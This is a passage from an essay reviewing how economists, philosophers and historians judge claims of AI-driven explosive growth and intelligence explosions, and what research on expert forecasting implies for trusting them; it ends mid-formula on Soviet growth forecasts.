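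Economists have methods for estimating elasticities, but no comparable method for estimating s, the share of all work that machines can do. The formula is theirs, but they need an AI specialist to say whether that share will be a third or nine tenths in 2035, and that figure largely determines the result.

### How quickly the last tasks go

A ceiling on output doesn't determine how fast the economy grows on the way there. A hundredfold rise in output means growth of more than 30% a year if it takes 17 years, but under 5% if it takes a century. Much of the argument between Clancy and Besiroglu was therefore about the pace of growth.

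Clancy relied on a model by Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Charles Jones. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treats AI as the latest form of an automation process more than two centuries old. In Clancy's simplified version of the model, inventors must complete every one of many tasks, and each task takes 1% more hours every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines automate half the tasks and the displaced workers stop working, invention does not speed up, because the other half takes as long as before. If those workers retrain for the remaining tasks, those tasks take half the time. If machines automate 1% of the tasks each year, retraining just offsets the growing difficulty, so the economy keeps growing at a steady 2%.

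This account explains how a century of automation could leave the growth rate unchanged. It also allows for explosive growth if machines start to take over tasks much faster or eventually take over all of them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a review of recent work, mentions a 2026 model in which a singularity is possible even with bottlenecks, provided that automation advances quickly enough.

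Besiroglu thought a sceptic also needed to claim both that AI will be unable to do something like a quarter of all tasks and that automating the rest will take about a century. He argued that output could still rise to roughly 10 to 100 times its level with a quarter of tasks left to people. The formula behind the table's last column gives a factor of 16, which means growth of 32% a year if the rise takes a decade, but under 6% if it takes fifty years. He expected the shorter end of that range, because he thought there would be enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks within a few decades of having enough for the first 20%.

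Clancy replied that all of this had been true before. Cranes replaced dockworkers, robots replaced people on assembly lines, and rising wages gave firms more reason to automate what was left, but the growth rate did not change. He suspected that Besiroglu's model was missing something important. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines did one small part of a process and needed expensive changes to everything around them, while AI that can do whatever a person can do could take over many tasks at once. That would be a real difference, but it is a prediction about the technology that an economist cannot confirm from the history of earlier machines.

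Jones and Tonetti tried to replace this kind of argument with measurement. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in several American industries and estimate when machines took over each one. From the results, they found that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, private businesses would have lost 87% of the total factor productivity (TFP) growth they achieved up to 2023. This evidence suggests that growth came mostly from moving work from people to machines, which improved faster.

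The paper rightly calls the ChatGPT estimates "heroic". If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the gap between machines and people across private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The paper is also a draft, dated March 2026, and includes a warning that its numbers may change.

They then projected the model forward, with machines gradually taking over both production and research. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Even in the slower case, growth eventually approaches 19% a year, but this takes a very long time.

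*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), by Bayesian Investor, discusses a version of Jones's analysis in which the fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but expects growth of at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Their views on the economics are similar. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, and expects bottlenecks to slow the acceleration.

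### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth and consider each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. Several of the objections rest on limits that are real but distant. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as humanity uses, and towns and cities cover about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold before land or energy ran short, even with no gains in efficiency. They consider absolute physical limits, such as the speed of light, even more distant.

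They worry more about regulation, an objection that Ben Jones and others raised in 2021. Erdil and Besiroglu answer with the example of the Industrial Revolution, when England banned skilled workers from emigrating and merchants from exporting machinery. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and the government had repealed the bans by the 1840s. The example shows how hard it is to keep a profitable technology from spreading to other countries, but it is weaker evidence about whether a country can restrict a technology at home, as many have done with nuclear power.

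They also take seriously the possibility that automation will be slow. A ten-thousandfold rise in output, spread evenly over 80 years, would be growth of only about 12% a year. But they doubt that the rise would be even. When tasks complement each other, automating the last few releases the gains that automating the earlier ones made possible, so most of the growth comes near the end. This is a good argument, provided that machines eventually automate every task.

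Unreliable AI could have the same effect as AI that lacks the ability, because firms might keep people in charge of important decisions if they could not trust the machines. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could plausibly prevent explosive growth if a quarter of tasks stayed with people for this reason and the elasticity were as low as a third. By their formula, output would still rise eightfold, which would count as explosive if it happened within about eight years.

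The remaining objections are that research might prove harder than expected, that people might insist on services provided by humans, that statistics might miss the growth, and that no earlier technology raised the growth rate. On the last objection, they agree with Clancy that most inventions don't raise the growth rate. Nuclear fusion, for example, would be valuable but would not lead to explosive growth. They think AI is different because it could allow investment to increase the supply of labour.

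Even if each objection to explosive growth is unlikely to be decisive, at least one of them may well be. Erdil and Besiroglu call five objections unlikely to be decisive and four very unlikely. Suppose each of the five has a 15% chance of being decisive and each of the four has a 5% chance. If the objections were independent, there would be only a 36% chance that none of them prevented explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are not independent, because several depend on the same elasticity and because very capable AI would help to get around many obstacles at once. This raises the chance that all nine fail.

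They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives, and that any probability under 20% is unreasonably low. Clancy's 10% to 20% is at or below the lowest probability they consider reasonable. Their confidence is a little hard to interpret, though, because their introduction gives roughly even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen, which fits their conclusion only if they think the automation is nearly certain. They also warn against high confidence in either direction, because they are using growth models well outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

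### What a growth economist can check

Past growth cannot settle the most important question, which is whether machines will ever be able to do every task. Jones and Tonetti ran their slower projection once with 3% of tasks permanently beyond machines, once with that share shrinking towards zero, and once with machines able to do everything. Growth eventually becomes very slow in the first run and explosive in the last, but all three look the same for the next 75 years, so an economist with perfect data until the end of the century could still not know which path the economy was on.

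Some signs might appear earlier if automation moves faster. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed several tests of whether an economic singularity was approaching, and concluded that it was not near. He thought the crucial issue was how well information could substitute for conventional inputs. One sign to watch is the share of income that goes to capital, which in Jones and Tonetti's model rises to 100% if machines take over all tasks. They put it at 35% in 1950, 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. Economists have several explanations for the recent rise that don't involve AGI.

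Growth models also cover only part of what worries people about a takeoff. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that bottlenecks slow the benefits of AI but may make the dangers arrive sooner. Because production needs every essential step, the steps AI can't do well limit its benefits, but disrupting a single step is enough to cause serious harm. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to attack the financial system long before AI had much effect on GDP, so a forecast of 3% growth is no reason to think AI will be safe.

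The models are most useful for testing whether a forecast is internally consistent. Suppose someone predicts that AI will do two thirds of all work, leave the rest to people, and raise growth to 30% a year for two decades. With an elasticity of 0.5, and with workers free to move to the remaining tasks, output can rise at most ninefold. Growth of 30% a year would reach that limit in just over eight years. An economist can say with some confidence that the forecast needs a higher elasticity, rapid progress in the work people still do, or AI that does more than two thirds of the work. She can't say which of these is true, because her model takes as given how much work AI can do, when it can do it, what it costs to run, and how hard the problems facing AI researchers will be.

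## How cognitive scientists, philosophers and historians have judged AGI claims

Growth economists need other people to tell them what AI will be able to do. Some cognitive scientists have tried to prove that engineers cannot build human-like AI by training it on data. Philosophers have argued over whether AI could improve itself explosively, and economic historians have used older technologies to estimate how quickly a new one changes an economy. All of them had to assume something about AI that their own field could not establish.

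### A proof about learning from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thinking is a form of computation and that a machine could therefore do it in principle. But they claim to have proved that nobody can build such a machine in practice by training it on examples of human behaviour. Iris van Rooij is a cognitive scientist, and her five co-authors include computer scientists and a philosopher.

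They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can keep collecting examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person did in it. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, small enough to fit in the available memory, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

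Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour by guessing. If one behaviour in four is human-like, guessing works 25% of the time, and A has to do only slightly better. The number n is the length of the description the situation needs. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². Ingenia needs only a small chance of finding such a program.

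Even this task is intractable, according to a result the authors call the Ingenia Theorem. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the size of the input. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, which a computer performing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. A method that takes 2^n steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years. An intractable problem has no method of the faster kind, so people may solve small cases but not large ones. The theorem depends on an unproven assumption that most computer scientists accept.

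The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples, is promised that either a small program can predict them perfectly or no small program can do appreciably better than guessing, and must work out which is true. An earlier result showed that this puzzle is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat guessing, the first case would be true, and repeated failure would point to the second. She could therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

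Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like but gets exponentially many situations wrong. They apply this conclusion to language, reasoning and perception as well as to the whole mind, and they reject the claim that AGI is inevitable in the foreseeable future.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found that the problem van Rooij et al. (2024) prove intractable is not the one they describe. They describe learning from examples of human behaviour, but their proof allows the examples to follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. Some such patterns are hopeless to learn, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to reverse. Human behaviour is much more structured. Chess players, for instance, mostly follow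 the rules of chess. A learning method could therefore work well on human behaviour and still fail on patterns that no human produces.

Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, also points out that the same proof would apply to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. It would show that computers cannot learn to classify the photographs, although they already have, or even learn to tell dark photographs from bright ones.

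A defender might reply that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour must contain patterns as hard as any other. But people have limited working memory and often need pen and paper. If the training data include their intermediate steps, the patterns may be much easier to learn. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" exactly and account for inductive biases, the assumptions built into a learning method that help it learn some kinds of pattern. Networks designed for images, for example, learn from photographs far more easily than a blind search would.

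This objection seems decisive against the claim to have a proof, but, as Guerzhoy says, it does not show that learning from data will lead to AGI. Van Rooij and colleagues could still be right that current methods will fail, but they would need evidence about actual data and actual methods. Their position on such evidence is hard to refute, because they say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. The kind of AI they argue about also differs from what most economists mean by AGI. A program that does a company's accounts need not make the same choices as a human accountant, as long as the accounts are right.

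### Two ways to do philosophy about self-improvement

In his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers split the argument for superintelligent machines into separate premises, which lets anyone who rejects the conclusion look for the step that fails. He argued that people will build human-level AI, that this will lead to AI above the human level, and that the better AI will lead to machines as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He added the condition that nothing, such as a disaster or a deliberate decision to stop, gets in the way. He allowed centuries for the first step, so he was hardly offering a forecast.

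The last step depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose an AI that is 10% more intelligent can design a successor that is another 10% more intelligent. If this continues for 100 rounds, intelligence grows almost 14,000-fold. If each percentage gain is instead a tenth smaller than the one before, starting with 10% and then 9%, intelligence never reaches three times its starting level. Chalmers thought denying the thesis might be the most promising way to resist his argument. Two years later, after a journal had published more than two dozen commentaries on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the thesis.

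In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He gives five reasons to doubt that self-improvement would then make it orders of magnitude more intelligent at an accelerating pace.

He begins with the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. In one model by Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He then argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He thinks AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problems get harder whether people or machines work on them.

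His third reason is bottlenecks, since a process can run only as fast as its slowest part. The fourth is physical limits, since chips overheat, their transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and new factories cost billions. Finally, Thorstad argues that large increases in computing power bring much smaller gains in intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power produced roughly linear improvements.

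Only the first of these arguments is mainly philosophical. The second and fifth are claims about diminishing returns, and their evidence comes from economists and computer scientists. The argument about slow components comes from Philippe Aghion and fellow economists, and the physical limits come from chip engineering. Borrowing is reasonable, but borrowed figures may depend on conventions in their original field. In chess, for example, a player with an Elo rating 400 points above an opponent's should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning, so whether chess programs improved slowly depends on which scale one uses.

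Thorstad is more convincing when he uses a borrowed figure to test somebody else's premise. Bostrom wrote the speed of an AI's improvement as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. If effort rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. Bostrom got an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He based this on the idea that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But as Thorstad points out, semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's Law going by spending far more on research. The history Bostrom cites therefore suggests that recalcitrance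 rises.

Thorstad also examines Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had said that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing much. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers, so intelligence and design ability are not the same thing.

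The main reply came from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, in the comments on Riley Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper. Sevilla pointed to Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model, in which output can accelerate even though ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI research. Falling research productivity therefore does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion.

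Thorstad accepted that diminishing returns were not decisive. He said he had offered them as one reason for doubt and had then asked for a strong argument on the other side. He added that his paper was about a technological singularity and that he was happy to leave the economic one to professional economists. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, could not see the distinction, since economists generally think technology is the main cause of long-run growth. The distinction is also awkward for Thorstad because so much of his evidence comes from economists. But Harris defended a version of the distinction, arguing that AI might do most jobs and speed up growth tenfold without becoming clever enough to overpower people.

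There was also disagreement about bottlenecks. One of Harris's readers objected that similar obstacles had not stopped computers from surpassing people at chess and Go. That is a fair objection to the claim that some bottleneck will always prevent progress, but chess is a weak comparison because mastering it required no new factories. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), self-improvement would fizzle out if extra research labour could not make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists can try to estimate from data whether it could. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a philosophical review of these criticisms, judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI enough, in a short time, to matter for safety.

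Without a decisive objection, how people judge the claim depends largely on how improbable an explosion seemed to them to begin with. A commenter on another *Summary* of the paper did not find an explosion extraordinary, because economic growth has accelerated over the long run and might continue to accelerate.

### Electric motors and the Industrial Revolution

People who think AI will change the economy slowly often compare it to electricity. The economic historian Paul David made the best-known version of this comparison in 1990, to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. When American factory owners first bought electric motors, many used one large motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The big gains came in the 1920s, after owners put motors on individual machines and rearranged their factories around the flow of work.

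David described a delay of about four decades and explained why it happened. The explanation is more useful than the number for judging AI, because people can check whether it applies. If a hospital must redesign its wards, records and legal responsibilities before AI helps much, electrification is a good guide. If a company can give an AI the same instructions, software and passwords it would give a new employee, the delay might be far shorter. Historians can explain why factories took so long, but they need AI specialists to tell them how much an employer would have to change.

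Other people prefer to compare AGI with the Industrial Revolution, when economic growth sped up, or with the whole history of the human economy. These comparisons lead to very different forecasts.

| Comparison | What happened | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Electrification | It took about 40 years to spread, and long-run US growth stayed near 2% | Large benefits, but little change in the growth rate |
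| The Industrial Revolution | Growth became many times faster than in farming societies | A lasting jump in the growth rate |
| World growth over a million years | Larger populations grew faster | Further acceleration, if AI can act as extra population |
| World population since 1900 | Growth accelerated, then slowed | A spurt that levels off |

The third row describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, as summarised in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Kremer found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the population. The last row, Thorstad's example, describes a curve that Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to world population in 1960, which reached infinity in 2026. The population is actually about 8 billion, and in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Both rows include the twentieth century,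 but a forecaster who stresses the long acceleration will expect something quite different from one who stresses how it ended.

A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the choice of past cases matters. If something has happened in s of n cases, the rule puts its chance of happening in the next case at (s + 1)/(n + 2). Electricity, cars, aeroplanes and computers arguably produced no large acceleration in growth, so using those four cases gives AI a 17% chance of producing one. Using the arrival of humans, farming and industry, which Robin Hanson counts as the three great jumps in growth, raises the chance to 80%.

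The choice of cases skews both lists. Hanson chose his three cases because growth jumped in each, so his list could not have produced a low number. The other list begins after the Industrial Revolution, so it leaves out steam power. To choose between them, a forecaster has to decide whether AI is a better tool for workers or a new supply of workers. Fisher and Severini would call this decision partly a belief about how technology changes, but it also depends on what AI can do.

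Historians could help more with a related dispute. Sevilla described accelerating growth as the norm for most of human history, which Thorstad called deeply misleading. He thought economies had moved from slower to faster kinds of growth, each of them steady. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, thought this sounded very much like accelerating growth. Better estimates of output before 1800 might show whether the change was gradual or came in steps, although evidence for the earliest periods will always be thin.

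### How the three fields compare with economics

Economists are most useful when they work out what follows from a stated assumption or measure something that a forecast depends on. Philosophers have done similar work. Chalmers identified the premise that an intelligence explosion needs, and Thorstad checked Bostrom's account of Moore's Law. Economists' conclusions are less secure where they have to assume how AI will behave. Nobody knows, for example, whether research on algorithms will follow the same course as research on drugs or chips.

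The proof about learning from data does not fit this pattern well. It is almost entirely about the structure of an argument, and Guerzhoy accepts that it holds for the general problem. But it reveals little about AGI, because AI developers face a different problem. Growth models can fail in the same way, if their equations describe an economy of people but not one of machines. Electrification is also an exception. Historians know reasonably well how long it took, but the figure is of little use until someone has shown that AI resembles the electric motor.

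Philosophers can also correct economists' models. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined the usual equation for an intelligence explosion, in which any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that this result comes from the choice of equation. If ability A starts at 10 and improves at the rate dA/dt = A × log(A), using natural logarithms, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time and more than 24 million after two. This growth is faster than exponential, but A never becomes infinite.

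Ord also asks how long each round of self-improvement takes. If every round takes six months, only six fit into three years, and ability is still finite after them, however large each gain. If the first round takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a single year. Ord concludes that ability cannot grow without limit before a fixed date unless the time per round falls rapidly towards zero. This conclusion doesn't depend on a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and AI companies could measure how long their own rounds take. One reason to doubt that the time will fall that far is that training runs last for months.

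## Whether expert judgement carries from one field to another

Economists, philosophers and historians who judge claims about AGI are working outside their own fields. Psychologists have studied since 1901 whether skill in one area carries over to another, and researchers have since compared many experts' forecasts with what later happened. Skill has usually been narrower than people expected, although specialists do have an advantage on some questions. None of this research concerns an event like AGI, which limits how much anyone can infer from it.

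### Practising one task and taking a test in another

Psychologists define near transfer as using a skill in a closely related task, such as driving an unfamiliar car. Far transfer is using a skill learned in one domain to do better in a very different one, such as using chess skills to get better at mathematics.

Around 1900, many teachers believed that hard subjects such as Latin strengthened the mind in general. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested people on one task before and after they practised another. In one experiment, participants practised estimating the areas of rectangles and learned the right answer after each guess. They became much more accurate with rectangles, but most improved less on other shapes, and some did not improve on those at all. The samples were tiny, with only six people in this experiment, but Thorndike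 and Woodworth drew a bold conclusion: practice helps with a second task only where the two tasks have elements in common.

One participant did learn something that was also useful for the new shapes. This person had noticed a tendency to guess too low and could correct for it with any shape.

Psychologists argued about far transfer for the rest of the century. Detterman (1993) thought it hardly ever happened. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that the dispute had lasted because researchers were comparing different kinds of transfer. They listed nine ways in which a test can differ from the original training. Three concern what people transfer, including how much they have to remember for themselves. The other six concern the setting: the subject, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose, whether people work alone or with others, and the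 form of the task, such as writing or speech. Barnett and Ceci found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but no evidence for or against it under other important ones, so they thought it misguided to look for one overall figure.

On this scheme, an economist who assesses an AI takeoff has changed subject, though she may be using the same equations in the same office. She has also changed purpose if she normally explains past growth and is now predicting future growth. How much she has to remember unprompted may also matter. At the NBER conference, the organisers told economists to assume transformative AI, so nobody had to notice without prompting that the usual tools applied to it. The need for a prompt might explain why economists can follow the premise well when someone gives it to them but still leave it out of their ordinary work.

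The largest body of evidence concerns children. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined experiments that tested whether learning chess or music, or practising holding information in mind for short periods, improved children's results in areas including mathematics, reading and intelligence. Children who learned music gained a quarter of a standard deviation more than children who did nothing extra, enough to move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. They gained only 0.03 of a standard deviation, or about one percentile, more than children who took up some other new activity. The benefit of memory training also shrank under this stricter comparison, from 0.18 to 0.05, although the training clearly improved children's performance on other memory tasks. Only one chess study made the stricter comparison, and it found a gain of 0.10. Much of the apparent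 benefit therefore seems to have come from excitement and high expectations.

Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), also covered adults, older people and video games. They estimated that the average far-transfer effect was zero after adjusting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. Some researchers think music is an exception. *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* reanalyses the data from a later study by Sala and Gobet and finds a significant benefit from music training, but this critique also accepts that far transfer is rare.

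This undermines one reason for deferring to eminent economists, which is that years of rigorous work have made them better thinkers about everything. Chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on cognitive tests, and Sala and Gobet think this is because clever people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it. The same is probably true of both economics and AI research, so cleverness doesn't help us choose between economists and AI researchers.

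The experiments are less relevant to an economist who applies a particular model to AI, because she needs only a problem that has enough in common with the ones she knows, not a stronger mind in general. Research on algorithms shares some elements with research on crops or chips, since in each case people put in effort and build on earlier discoveries. But discoveries about algorithms can also improve the researcher, and Cunningham and colleagues had to add this to Jones's model.

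### When experience leads to good intuition

People also become experts through experience, and some of them develop remarkable intuition. Nurses in one intensive care unit could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they could not explain how. By contrast, when Daniel Kahneman was a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident.

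Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), tried to explain such differences. Klein had spent his career studying the intuition of people such as fire commanders, and Kahneman had spent his documenting mistakes. They expected to disagree, but they agreed that intuitive expertise requires two conditions. First, the environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, such as signs that a burning building is about to collapse. Second, people must be able to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

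Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who often felt that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and his predictions came true.

Applied to AGI, the two conditions separate questions that people often treat as one.

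| Judgement | Is the environment regular? | Is feedback prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| How well the next AI model will do on a familiar test | Fairly, as long as methods stay similar | Within months |
| How quickly hospitals will buy an AI product | Partly, to judge by earlier software | Within a few years |
| When AGI will arrive | Nobody knows, because it has never happened | Only when it arrives |
| How fast the economy will grow afterwards | Growth has been steady for a century, but AGI might change that | Only after AGI |

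Nobody meets both conditions for the last two questions. Even if the arrival of AGI followed strict regularities, it would happen only once. A fire commander who had seen only one fire would not have good intuitions about fires. Repeated experience with weaker systems may help, but only if AGI behaves like them.

Many experts have real skill in some of their tasks and none in others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it normal. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Financial analysts may judge a company's prospects well but cannot tell whether its shares are underpriced. Their success at the first task makes them confident about the second, and they don't notice that they lack skill at it. Similarly, an AI engineer who keeps guessing correctly about the next model risks overconfidence about unemployment, and an economist who forecasts next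 year's inflation well risks it when dismissing AGI.

These conditions apply to intuition, not to explicit reasoning. An economist who derives a result from a growth model does not need decades of feedback, because anyone can check the algebra right away. But she relies largely on intuition to choose the model and to decide whether a result of 30% growth is a discovery or a sign of a mistake.

### Forecasts by specialists

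In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported the best-known test of experts' forecasts. He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and by 2003 they had given more than 80,000 probabilities. Typically, they estimated how likely something was to increase, decrease or stay about the same over the next few years. Each person answered questions inside and outside their own field. Specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields. On changes of leader, shifts in policy and economic indicators, they also had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past frequencies. Style of thinking made more difference than being a specialist, as people who explained most things with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialism.

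Kahneman and Klein took this study to show that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They argued that the twentieth century would have been very different if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and that nobody could have foreseen how.

They may have gone too far. Tetlock had also collected a few much longer-range forecasts, which he could not score until 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared them with what had happened. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters judged how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also answered 40 questions about secession and border changes. There were 13 forecasters in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons, and 34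 in 1997, including eleven specialists in nuclear weapons and nine in borders.

Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast with the Brier formula,

(f − x)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

| Average score | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
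|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| The overall frequency of change, given as the answer to every question | about 0.08 | 0.128 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists made clearly smaller errors than the others. On borders they did no better, and everyone's errors grew about two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast. Nearly all of the specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons came from telling which countries were likely to acquire them. The specialists overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread, but by less than the others did, so they were not exaggerating the danger to make their subject seem more important.

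The study is small, and participants reported for themselves whether they were specialists. The nuclear result rests on only three countries that changed status, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Even so, it counts against the claim that nobody can say anything useful about world politics 25 years ahead. A nuclear programme needs reactors, enriched uranium and a government that wants a bomb, and specialists knew which countries had them. If AGI depends on similarly observable things, such as computing power, specialists in those things may have some advantage, but if it depends on an insight nobody has had yet, they may have no more advantage than the border specialists had.

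Two other studies tested academics on questions closer to their own work. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work under fifteen kinds of incentive at a dull task, pressing two keys alternately for ten minutes. The forecasts were fairly good, and their average was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. But professors did no better than more junior academics, and neither citations nor experience with similar experiments helped. The experts as a group made smaller errors than students and online workers, but were no better at ranking the incentives by effectiveness.

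*Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change* (Igor Grossmann and co-authors, 2023) reports two forecasting tournaments held during the COVID-19 pandemic. Teams of social scientists, 86 in the first tournament and 120 in the second, saw past data on topics such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and forecast the monthly figures for up to a year. On average, they did no better than simple statistical methods, such as assuming that the latest figure would not change, or than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the specific topic, included several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data.

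Broad authority, such as being a professor or a social scientist, seems to do little to make forecasts more accurate, but knowledge of the exact subject sometimes helps a good deal. Someone choosing between two economists on AGI should probably give more weight to which one has studied automation than to which is more famous. Averaging many experts' forecasts helps when their errors are random, but it cannot remove an error that they all share.

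### Recessions and the Soviet economy

An AGI takeoff would be a sharp break in economic growth, and economists have a track record on smaller breaks. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined forecasts for 63 countries, which had 153 recessions between 1992 and 2014. The average private-sector forecast had predicted only five of them by April of the preceding year. Forecasters usually saw that something was wrong as a recession approached, but they revised their forecasts too slowly and underestimated its severity until the recession year was almost over. Official forecasts were nearly identical to private ones, and both also missed strong booms.

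Missed recessions limit how much reassurance a forecast of normal growth can give. Suppose one year in ten brings a recession, and economists never raise a false alarm. If they miss 148 recessions out of 153, a forecast of growth for next year lowers the chance of a recession only from 10% to about 9.7%, because they would have predicted growth in almost any case. An economist who expects 2% growth in 2040 may be right, but if she would expect 2% whether or not a takeoff was coming, her forecast is very weak evidence against one.

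The comparison is a little unfair to economists. Recessions can start with a sudden panic or a policy mistake, and governments try to prevent any they see coming. A takeoff might give more warning, as investment rises and AI does more and more jobs. But the slow revisions suggest that many economists would be late to change their minds even then.

The economist John Horton, quoted by Cunningham in *Taking AGI Literally*, doubts that economists are especially insightful about very big questions. He cites their record on the Soviet Union as a reason for modesty. In his view, leading economists in the decades after the Second World War were "far less accurate" about where the country was heading than an ordinary member of the John Birch Society, a far-right American anti-communist group.

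David Levy and Sandra Peart (2011), in *Soviet Growth and American Textbooks*, provide some evidence on the first half of this. They compared successive editions of American textbooks, including the most influential, Paul Samuelson's *Economics*. In the 1961 edition, Samuelson put the Soviet economy at about half the size of the American one and suggested that it might overtake as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. The time needed for an economy to catch up from half the size is roughly

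t = ln 2 / d

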